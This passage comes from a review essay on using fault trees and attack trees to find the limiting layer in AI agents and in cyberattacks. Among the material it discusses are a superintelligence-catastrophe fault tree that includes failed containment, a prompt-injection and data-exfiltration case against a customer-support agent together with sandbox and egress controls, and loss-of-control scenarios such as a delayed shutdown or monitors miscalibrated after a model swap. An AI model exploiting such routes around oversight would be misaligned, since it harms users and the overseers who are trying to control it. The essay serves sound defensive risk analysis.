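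Another of Schneier's trees covers PGP, a program for encrypting email. In 1999, users worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The tree showed that key length hardly mattered. Encryption was necessary to PGP's security, but it wasn't the limiting layer, because stealing a passphrase was far easier than breaking the encryption.

The limit also depends on the attacker. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, while graduate students probing a system's security rarely use blackmail.

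#### What an attack tree means

Schneier explained attack trees informally, and Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* defines them mathematically. It treats an attack as a collection of components, which are the actions at the bottom of the tree, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all attacks it allows. Its example is a tree for getting a free lunch, which reduces to six attacks. One is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window, and another is to order a meal and run.

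This set closely resembles a list of cut sets, with two differences. An action the attacker has to perform twice appears twice, because it costs twice as much. And a longer attack stays in the set even if part of it would be enough.

Under this definition, the branches between the goal and the leaves only organise the diagram. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two trees with the same set of attacks are equivalent, and that two simple rewriting rules are enough to turn one into the other. An analyst could therefore group the same leaves by stage or by layer and get the same attacks. To learn anything about layers, the analyst has to name the responsible layer in each leaf.

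Mauw and Oostdijk also set out when an analyst can calculate a quantity by working up the tree. One that works is the minimum skill an attack requires:

$$\text{skill}(T) = \min_{A \in T}\ \max_{c \in A}\ \text{skill}(c)$$

Each attack $A$ is as hard as its hardest component $c$, and the attacker picks the attack whose hardest component is easiest. This bottleneck calculation finds the hardest action, but that action may depend on several layers.

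To stop one attack, a defender needs to block only the component that is cheapest to block. Mauw and Oostdijk add these costs together to get the cost of stopping every attack, and show that working up the tree can give a different result.

The two restaurant attacks show why. Suppose that demanding payment in advance costs 3, barring the bathroom window costs 2 and guarding the door costs 2. Blocking each attack separately at its cheapest component costs 2 + 2 = 4. But both attacks begin with ordering a meal, so demanding payment in advance stops both for 3. Each option corresponds to a minimal path set, one containing the order and the other containing the window and the door.

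### How the calculations differ

Budde and colleagues prove that basic attack trees and fault trees are mathematically equivalent. The same diagram can describe a wooden gate that gives way because the planks rot or the hinges rust, and one that somebody breaks down by cracking the planks or forcing the hinges. Both have the same minimal cut sets. The differences lie in the figures that analysts attach to the diagram and in how they combine them:

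| Quantity | Fault tree | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at an OR gate | Probability that at least one event occurs | Probability of the most promising option |
| Time at an AND gate | The longest time, since parts wear out simultaneously | The sum of the times, if one attacker does one thing after another |
| Other common measures | Failure rates | Cost, skill and damage |

The rule for OR gates matters most when an analyst is looking for a limit. In one of Budde and colleagues' small trees, the top event has a probability of 0.455 if the tree describes failures and 0.35 if it describes attacks, although the basic events have the same probabilities in both cases.

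A route's importance depends on whether the attacker can try more than one. Suppose two independent routes succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If the attacker can try both, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.7, and improving the weaker route to 0.45 raises it to 0.725. If the attacker can try only one, they choose the better route and succeed with probability 0.5 both before and after the improvement, so small improvements to any route except the best have no effect.

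Budde and colleagues explain the maximum by saying that an attacker picks the most promising option instead of trying everything. They add that the probabilities of attacks are "very hard to know", which makes a total less meaningful. The maximum suits an attacker with one chance, but the fault tree's rule is more accurate for an attacker who can try several routes with little effort and without being caught.

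Like standard fault trees, basic attack trees ignore order, so they represent a series of stages as an AND gate that doesn't record which stage comes first. Some extensions add a sequential AND gate, and others add nodes for defences. None of the 12 kinds of tree that Budde and colleagues compare covers accidental failures, attacks and defences together.

### The adaptive adversary

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by observing many valves, but an attacker's next move depends on what the attacker knows and wants, and often on what the defender has just done. The US National Research Council raised this objection in its 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, criticising the department for treating terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities.

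Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic methods, arguing that every probability, including that of an attacker's choice, is conditional on what the analyst knows. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes them as writing that "there is no fundamental difference in this type of conditioning" between terrorism and engineered systems. Ezell and colleagues proposed measuring risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times its consequences.

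Brown and Cox answer with small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the middle one. The attacker's knowledge of the ranking makes it wrong. In another, an attacker with no idea what will work tries whatever the experts rank first, so any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct.

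Both examples require the attacker to see the analysis, but Brown and Cox give a third that does not. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Undefended, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, cutting its toll to 100,000, or divide the budget, cutting each plan's toll to 200,000. An analyst using the conventional method predicts that the attacker will choose B and therefore recommends spending the whole budget on defending against B.

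Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

$$\text{Defend B only: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

$$\text{Divide the budget: } 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

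The conventional recommendation is worse by 36,000 lives, even though the initial estimates of 30% and 60% were correct. If the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly, defending B alone would be right.

Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. Brown and Cox recommend working out a range of possible probabilities and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case.

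The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The figure of 576,000 comes from applying ordinary probability theory to a description of the problem that includes the attacker's research. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model such research with decision trees or game trees, which supports Ezell and colleagues in principle. But Brown and Cox have the stronger case in practice, because a defender seldom knows what an attacker can find out.

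The objection applies to the numbers but not to the logic. A combination of conditions that is enough for an attack remains enough whether or not the attacker chooses it. Path sets also remain valid, as long as the tree includes every route. Schneier warns that an analyst can always forget a route, and an attacker has good reason to look for it.

Importance measures that use probabilities are more sensitive to attackers changing their behavior. A ranking that is right when the analyst makes it may become wrong once a defender acts on it, as when the burglar switches from bribes to threats. In an AI attack pipeline, this applies most clearly to the operator and the target environment, where people respond to one another.

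### Proposals for AI

#### A fault tree for superintelligence

The earliest of the published proposals concerns a much larger event than a cyberattack. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

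- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Humans create an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum drew the fault tree but assigned no probabilities, because too many of the quantities were highly uncertain. They also did not work out the minimal cut sets. The tree describes events and conditions, some of which follow one another like stages, but it doesn't divide the AI into layers.

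Barrett and Baum were also unsure about the tree's logic. One branch covers four safety measures that developers could build in before the AI starts improving itself. Nobody knew whether one measure would be enough or all four were necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If one measure is enough, the branch has a single minimal cut set, in which all four fail. If all four are necessary, it has four minimal cut sets with one failure each. The choice of gate can therefore determine whether the branch looks well protected or fragile before anyone has estimated a probability.

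#### Aspects as bottlenecks

Barrett and Baum thought that superintelligence resembled other technological risks closely enough for established methods to work. But in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that fault trees of component failures can be insufficient, because a modern AI model doesn't divide into mechanical parts and can fail in ways nobody has listed. This objection applies more strongly to a fault tree of a model's internals than to one that treats the model as a single part alongside its tools.

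Their framework describes an AI system by four categories of aspects: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (the inputs, settings and access that let it act) and the parts of society it affects. In their bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one aspect at a time, holds the others fixed and considers what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level.

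Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to a search for the binding constraint, because it varies one part and keeps the rest constant. But it produces a set of possible harms, and identifying the binding constraint requires knowing how much more often the whole attack would succeed. Because it considers the highest plausible level, it may also single out an aspect that matters only after a very large improvement.

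Aspects match layers only loosely. Capabilities and knowledge belong mainly to the model, while affordances include tools, access and much of what a scaffold provides. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to look for combinations. In one example, reasoning ability, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access together enable sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would allow, so they have the form of a minimal cut set with three members.

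Wisakanto and colleagues turned the framework into a workbook for assessors. Fault trees have a small role in it, as one aid for reasoning backwards from a harm to its causes.

#### Cut sets for setting priorities

An advanced AI system could cause harm in more ways than anyone has time to quantify. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest starting with the minimal cut sets, which they describe as the most direct pathways to failure. They liken this to the search for attack bottlenecks by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

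A bottleneck is only loosely comparable to a minimal cut set, because it is one difficult stage rather than a whole combination of events that is enough for an attack. If every route passes through that stage, it is closer to a path set with one member, because blocking it stops the attack. Neither the list of cut sets nor the list of path sets shows how difficult the stage is.

Touzet and colleagues propose the approach without carrying it out, though they sketch a fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include convincing AI-generated fake media, a failure of human oversight, and amplification by a platform's recommendation algorithms. These events involve different actors, which is a step towards modelling layers, but the sketch doesn't separate a model from its scaffold.

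Vukmirovic (2026), head of information security at the company Numan, has made a similar suggestion for testing agents. It appears in the abstract of a talk listed for a November conference held by OWASP, a software security organisation. The abstract advises a team to pick one disaster to prevent, draw the fault tree and use the minimal cut sets to decide which tests to run and which controls to add first. It takes its examples from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and reports no results from a real system. It mentions chains of conditions but doesn't assign them to layers or stages.

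Vukmirovic argues that attack trees show the routes to a bad outcome, while fault tree analysis shows which route to close first. Budde and colleagues prove that the two kinds of tree are equivalent, so a fault tree with the same basic events as an attack tree adds no new routes. Any advantage has to come from the probabilities, or from engineers' habit of calculating cut sets and importance.

#### Attack trees for a deployed agent

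Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, went further by applying attack trees to a particular deployment. They modelled a software developer who runs a booking platform and uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, for tasks that include customer support. The agent can run commands, use files, browse the web and send messages. In this analysis, a human attacker targets the agent.

In the case they describe most fully, a malicious customer wants other customers' personal data. The attacker has two objectives, and both must succeed: manipulating the model with instructions hidden in a message (prompt injection), and getting the data out of the system. For each objective $o$, the analysts list the possible vectors $v$, which are specific ways in through the system's components. They rate the likelihood $L(v)$ of each as low, moderate or high and combine the ratings:

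$$L = \max_{v \in o_1} L(v)\ \text{ or }\ \max_{v \in o_2} L(v), \text{ whichever is lower}$$

The attacker uses the easiest vector for each objective, and the harder objective limits the likelihood of the whole attack. Multiplying that likelihood by the impact gives a risk score. The default setup scored 9, the highest rating. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access blocked one way to send the data out, but the score stayed at 9 because the messaging tools worked outside the sandbox. Restricting who could receive emails and cleaning the agent's output blocked the remaining ways and cut the score to 3.

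The model remained just as easy to manipulate, because the agent has to read customer emails. The defenders reduced the risk by changing the tools and permissions around the model. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that such architectural controls are the most effective, but they based the scores on expert judgement and didn't test the controls against real attacks.

The scoring rule also assumes a single limit. It would give the booking agent the scaffold's 60% whether or not the model was perfect, and so leave out the small gain from a better model. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact.

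MATRA covers something like both stages and layers, since its objectives resemble stages of an attack and its vectors identify the components involved. Those components belong to the victim's system, so the analysis locates weaknesses in the victim's defence but does not identify what limits an attacker's own model or scaffold.

#### The missing application

No published study appears to have used minimal cut sets to find which layer limits a system made of a model and a scaffold. Touzet and colleagues cite only one fault tree, ASI-PATH, in their survey of work on AI risk scenarios. The later proposals either use trees for another purpose or recommend cut sets without calculating any for a working agent. A direct application would need basic events that separate the layers, and a success rate for each layer measured while the other layers are held fixed.

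## Where language-model agents break the method's assumptions

Fault trees rely on components behaving like a relay, which either opens or sticks, usually fails independently of other parts, and does the same job whatever parts surround it. Agents built on language models often behave differently. Some of these differences only make the results less precise. An analyst can handle performance that varies between runs by defining events more narrowly, and can add retries to the calculation. Shared errors, layers that compensate for one another, and attack routes missing from the tree are more serious because they can change which layer appears to be the limit.

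### Binary events

In a fault tree, a basic event either occurs or doesn't, and a single probability describes how often it occurs. An agent can get part of a task right, and it can succeed on one run and fail on another with the same input.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested an agent that reads chemicals' official hazard statements on the European Chemicals Agency's website. They gave saved web pages for nine substances to three models, ten times each, and counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the right statements. On the seven substances with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 10% of runs, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 43%.

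Qwen's 43% failure rate is an average over seven substances. It failed every time on three of them and never on the other four, so a fault tree with a single "Qwen fails" event would have the right average probability but the wrong probability for each substance.

Tunctürk and colleagues deal with this by dividing the inputs into types. They estimate a range of failure probabilities for each type and weight the types by how often each is likely to come up:

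$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_{\text{sys},k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of inputs that belong to type $k$, and $\theta_{\text{sys},k}$ is the probability that the system fails on that type. With few tests, the ranges are wide. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, yet its estimated failure probability runs from 0.05% to 3.6%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation counts ten runs on one substance as ten separate pieces of evidence. Counting each substance only once raised the upper end to 34%.

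The analyst also has to decide what success rate counts as being able to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, measures a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it. The tasks that agents complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than the ones they complete half the time. Fixing the type of task and the required success rate turns a graded capability into a usable event, so this mismatch mainly makes the analysis less precise.

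### Independence and common-cause failure

Fault tree calculations usually assume that basic events are independent. In an agent, one model may plan the work, carry it out and check the result. If it misunderstands the request, it will probably do all three badly.

Assuming that steps are independent distorts the result differently depending on whether the task needs all of them or just one. Suppose a model performs three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the task needs all three and they are independent, the agent succeeds 12.5% of the time. But if every step depends on whether the model understands the request, they all succeed or fail together, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time. If any one step is enough, independence predicts 87.5%, but the true figure is still 50%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the agent on long chains of steps and overestimates the value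 of alternative steps. It also leads the analyst to count the model as three mediocre components when it is really one.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for shared company and architecture.

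These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. Calculating an AND gate requires the probability that both are wrong on the same question. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a direct measurement from a triage system with three agents, where joint errors were 3.53 times as common as independence would predict. In that system, 57% of errors occurred while the agents agreed. Identical mistakes matter most when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

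The common cause can also lie outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that agents with different models still fail together if they all rely on the same corrupted search index or faulty tool. The connections between agents also matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 29,000-run experiment in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks because the evidence could reach its destination by another path, while agents in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

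Reliability engineers represent common-cause failure with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. Tunctürk and colleagues used one when they combined their three models in a majority vote. If $\theta_V$ is the probability that the voting software fails and $\Phi$ is the probability that at least two models fail, the whole system fails with probability

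$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1 - \theta_V)\,\Phi$$

The software that counts the votes is a single point of failure, so adding models can't bring the system's failure probability below the software's own, $\theta_V$. The shared cause is modeled as an event that defeats all three models at once, with a probability equal to a fraction $\gamma$ of the strongest model's failure probability.

The vote was estimated to fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time, which is worse than GPT-5-mini alone. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 only moved the upper end to 7.2%, whereas making the voting software fail 5% of the time moved the whole range to 8.3–10.8%.

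The small effect of $\gamma$ is partly a result of the formula. GPT-5-mini almost never failed, so any fraction of its failures is close to zero, and the formula can't represent a cause of failure that only the two weaker models share. If Qwen had also failed whenever Gemini did, the pair could have outvoted GPT-5-mini in about 10% of runs on the harder substances, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. They never failed together, although about three such runs would be expected under independence. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so if those substances were random, there was a 4 in 7 chance that they wouldn't overlap.

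Modeling dependence with a single factor takes much less work than estimating the correlation between each pair of parameters. A model with five parameters has ten such pairs, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified because a language model that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. A fault tree has to include a shared cause as its own event, with a measured probability.

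### Fixed order

Standard fault trees assume that the order of events doesn't matter and that a failed component stays failed. Agents break these assumptions when they retry, change their plans or loop back to earlier steps.

Dynamic fault trees can represent some of this. Grimstad and Morozov list three extra gates:

- **Priority AND (PAND):** the output occurs only if the inputs fail in a particular order. A broken date check does harm if it breaks before the booking agent picks the wrong day, but not if it breaks afterwards.
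- **Functional dependency (FDEP):** one event makes several others happen. Losing the network connection disables the flight search and the payment tool together.
- **SPARE:** a backup takes over when the main component fails, as when the agent switches to a second payment service.

Another extension, the repairable fault tree, lets failed components return to service. Analysts usually calculate probabilities for a dynamic tree by turning it into a Markov chain, which describes the system's possible states and the chances of moving between them, given only the present state.

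A very small chain shows why retries matter. Suppose each attempt at a booking succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent notices a failed attempt and starts again with probability $r$. The probability $P$ of eventual success satisfies

$$P = p + (1 - p)\,r\,P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{p}{1 - (1 - p)\,r}$$

If $p$ is 60%, an agent that never notices its failures succeeds 60% of the time. One that notices half of them succeeds 75% of the time, and one that notices 90% succeeds 94% of the time. The part that detects errors may therefore be what limits the agent, even if another part makes the errors.

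The chain assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which could be wrong in either direction. Touzet and colleagues note that an attacker whose first 100 phishing attempts failed will use what they learned in the 101st, so treating the attempts as independent underestimates the risk of an eventual breach. But an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's repeated runs, which found that an agent's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Restarting a failed agent from scratch will often produce the same failure.

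Newer agents seem better at recovering from mistakes within a run. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes far better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. A Markov chain can model this learning if its states record what the agent has already tried, but the number of states then grows quickly.

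Ignoring order mostly makes the analysis less precise. The list of causes remains correct, but a tree that leaves out retries will overstate the importance of errors that the agent normally catches.

### Long tasks as a series system

The simplest published model of agents on long tasks has no recovery at all. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a human would need. If $\lambda$ is this constant failure rate (the hazard rate) and $T_{50}$ is the length of task the agent completes half the time, the probability of completing a task of length $t$ is

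$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

If a long task is a series system of many independent subtasks, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord compared the formula with METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The formula predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which matched the prediction within the margin of error. The formula's curve fitted the results about as well as METR's own, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one.

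The fit was judged by eye, and Ord called the results "merely suggestive". The pattern also didn't extend to people. Humans completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Task length also predicts failure better on some benchmarks than on others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

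Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was a fit of the same data to a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter $k$ for the way the rate changes:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The parameter $s$ sets the time scale. A $k$ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a $k$ below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Every model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had a $k$ of about 0.37.

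The difference is large when agents must be highly reliable. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant rate implies that it completes 52-second tasks 99% of the time. A Weibull with a $k$ of 0.6 shortens those tasks to about three seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and implies a 99% length about 20 times as long, so Ord considers such figures very uncertain.

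Zhao argues that the data can't show a declining rate either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.3. The agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. It seems to survive the first hour 60% of the time, the second 75% and the third 84%. Its failure rate on each task is constant, but hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the runs that survive. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are compatible with constant rates and even with rising ones, provided they aren't too steep.

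Repeated runs offer a way to tell these apart. Under a constant rate, two runs of a one-hour task are exposed to as much risk as one run of a two-hour task. More generally,

$$\Pr(\text{two runs both succeed at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

where $k$ now describes how the rate changes within each task. Zhao applied this to METR's data for models that complete tasks of at least 100 minutes half the time. Comparing runs from separate batches, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five such models in METR's older data. In the newer data they did so for three of the five that had enough runs. But when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times and left out those with estimated times, none of the ten models in the newer data gave a clear result.

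The calculation also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving the model Qwen3-8B 100 chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. The model attempted each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones.

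A follow-up experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop. Both models were small and the task was artificial, but the results show that the assumption can fail. Scores that record only whether the whole task succeeded usually can't reveal such a failure, so Zhao recommends also recording whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

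Ord's original formula remains a useful baseline for tasks about as long as those an agent completes half the time. It doesn't identify a limiting layer, because its failure rate combines failures from the model, the scaffold and everything else.

### Separable components

An analyst who changes one probability in a fault tree normally keeps the others fixed. Zhao's experiment shows this can go wrong even within a single model, since the same step became harder when the task around it grew. The problem is worse between layers, because a strong model can compensate for a weak scaffold, and a strong scaffold for a weak model.

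Suppose a booking agent with a weak model and a weak scaffold succeeds 20% of the time. Upgrading either one raises this to 60%, and upgrading both raises it to 65%. Each upgrade adds 40 percentage points if made first but only five if made second. Neither layer is the limit by itself, and a single importance measure for each would not show that one can replace the other.

The boundary between the model and scaffold layers also moves as models improve. An agent that repeats failed actions needs a scaffold that detects the repetition and stops it. A newer model that adapts to its mistakes needs this less, so a basic event such as "the scaffold misses a repeated error" becomes less important even though the scaffold hasn't changed. But Cemri and colleagues, cited in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better base models wouldn't be enough to fix all the failures they found in multi-agent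 systems. They studied more than 1,600 runs in seven multi-agent frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure, including poor task routing and agents working towards conflicting goals.

Stages can be hard to separate too. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divides the work of agent teams into four stages and finds that 67% of failed runs had failures at two or more stages, while only 20% had a failure at exactly one. Failures to integrate the agents' results always occurred alongside a failure at another stage, so they may often result from earlier problems. If so, repairing only the stage where the problem becomes visible would achieve little.

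This assumption fails badly when the goal is to find the limiting layer. A success rate for "the model" or "the scaffold" applies only to the combination tested. The best available fix is to estimate each layer's performance given the state of the others, which requires a different kind of diagram.

### Bayesian networks as an alternative

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. A fault tree is a special case whose gate tables contain only zeros and ones. A Bayesian network can hold the booking agent's four success rates (20%, 60%, 60% and 65%) in one table, which a single AND or OR gate can't represent.

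Jackson and colleagues compared such networks with other methods, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They see two main advantages: the networks show explicitly how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, and analysts can update the probabilities when a new test or incident report arrives.

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so modeling an agent that returns to an earlier step requires an extension, such as a separate copy of each variable for each point in time. A variable's probability table also grows exponentially with its number of causes, so a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. There is little historical data for most of these, and experts find them hard to estimate well.

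Workshop participants doubted that adding detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor, because a complex model can look precise while depending on guesses. They did not agree on which kinds of AI risk suit fault trees, Bayesian networks or other diagrams, but they increasingly agreed that the field will need several models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing models built on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the possible defences in the same order, and that ranking may be what a decision-maker needs. The same comparison would be a suitable way to test a ranking of layers.

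Most existing risk models describe one attack against one set of defences. Analysts can add defenders' responses to the diagram, but then they have to estimate even more probabilities. They could instead replace the models frequently or simulate attackers and defenders as interacting agents. Participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

### Completeness

A fault tree covers only the causes its authors thought of. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that hide the error.

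Even a small system can fail by a route that isn't in its diagram. In the chemicals study, the vote among three models went wrong only once in 90 runs. Gemini's service was unavailable, so the software used the two remaining answers and required them to agree. Qwen had left out a hazard statement, so the vote dropped it. Tunctürk and colleagues had not included this fallback in their network.

Minimal path sets are reliable only if the tree includes every route, and a missing route also makes the calculated risk too low. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current AI risk models give lower bounds on risk. These are useful for comparing defences or finding the main routes, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound.

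An incomplete list of attack routes therefore seriously undermines claims about safety. It does less harm to a comparison of layers along known routes, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a ranking across all routes. Other methods can help an analyst find missing routes, but none can prove that the list is complete.

### Systems-theoretic methods

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to start from failed components. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how a company that uses an AI coding agent on its own software could lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered fault trees but set them aside for two reasons. Fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts, but harm can also arise when every part works as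 designed. The method also needs a clear triggering event, which may not exist if control erodes gradually.

The booking agent that buys a ticket for the wrong day illustrates the first objection. The scaffold may have cut old messages to save space, as its developers intended, and the model may have given a reasonable answer to the text it received. The ticket is then wrong even though no component failed. Fault trees can represent some cases like this. The handbook by Vesely and colleagues includes command faults, in which a component works properly in response to a wrong signal. But the analyst has to think of the interaction before adding it to the tree.

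The second objection is weaker for a cyberattack, where the top event is usually clear. Carlucci and colleagues accept that analysts can divide cyber misuse into steps using ATT&CK and estimate some of the numbers from decades of threat intelligence. They contrast this with loss of control, which has no comparable list of steps and no catastrophic precedents.

In place of fault trees they used three methods, each with its own question:

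- **Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)** examines published plans for gaps in responsibility. Applied to AI companies' safety frameworks and related documents, it showed that they name someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can reduce it.
- **Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** treats the organisation as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be unsafe. In one scenario, the safety team correctly decides to shut down an agent, but internal procedures delay the command until the damage is done.
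- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** looks for ways in which ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to harm. One of its findings is that replacing the model overnight leaves the monitoring software calibrated for the old one.

FRAM also showed that the same company policies shape how developers write software, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its work and when monitoring raises an alarm. If pressure to work faster loosens those policies, all four safeguards weaken together. A fault tree could include this as a common-cause event once somebody has noticed it, so these methods complement fault trees well by helping to find missing causes.

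FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an opponent who deliberately works around the controls. It also assumes that technology behaves consistently, which Carlucci and colleagues had to override for an AI agent. They worked from public documents instead of observing a company, and acknowledge that other analysts would probably have found a different set of hazards.

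Carlucci and colleagues did not use any of the three methods to rank components by probability, so their results can't show which layer is the binding constraint. They also declined to rank the hazards they found, because likelihood estimates based on public information would look better founded than they are. They leave that task to analysts inside AI companies, who can see the incident histories and the records of monitoring and review.

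## Expert estimates of which attack stages are hardest

Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank hazards using public information alone, but two other groups have published estimates for the stages of a cyberattack. Google DeepMind asked security experts what each stage costs, and the research organisation SaferAI asked how likely each step is to succeed, with and without AI. Both groups also used data on real attacks.

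### What each stage costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that some stages of an advanced attack take so much time and expertise that only well-funded groups can manage them. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed, many more people could carry out such attacks. They consider the resulting collapse in attack costs the main cyber risk from advanced AI, and propose tracking it the way economists track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a basket of typical attacks.

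Their method has four steps:

1. **Choose the basket.** They examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with reports of other incidents, and chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker.
2. **Find the bottlenecks** in each type of attack.
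3. **Choose tests** that measure whether AI makes those bottlenecks cheaper to overcome.
4. **Run the tests** on a model and combine the results into a score for how far it could lower attackers' costs.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose the seven attack types partly because AI seemed likely to help with them, so the sample may overstate how much AI would help attacks in general.

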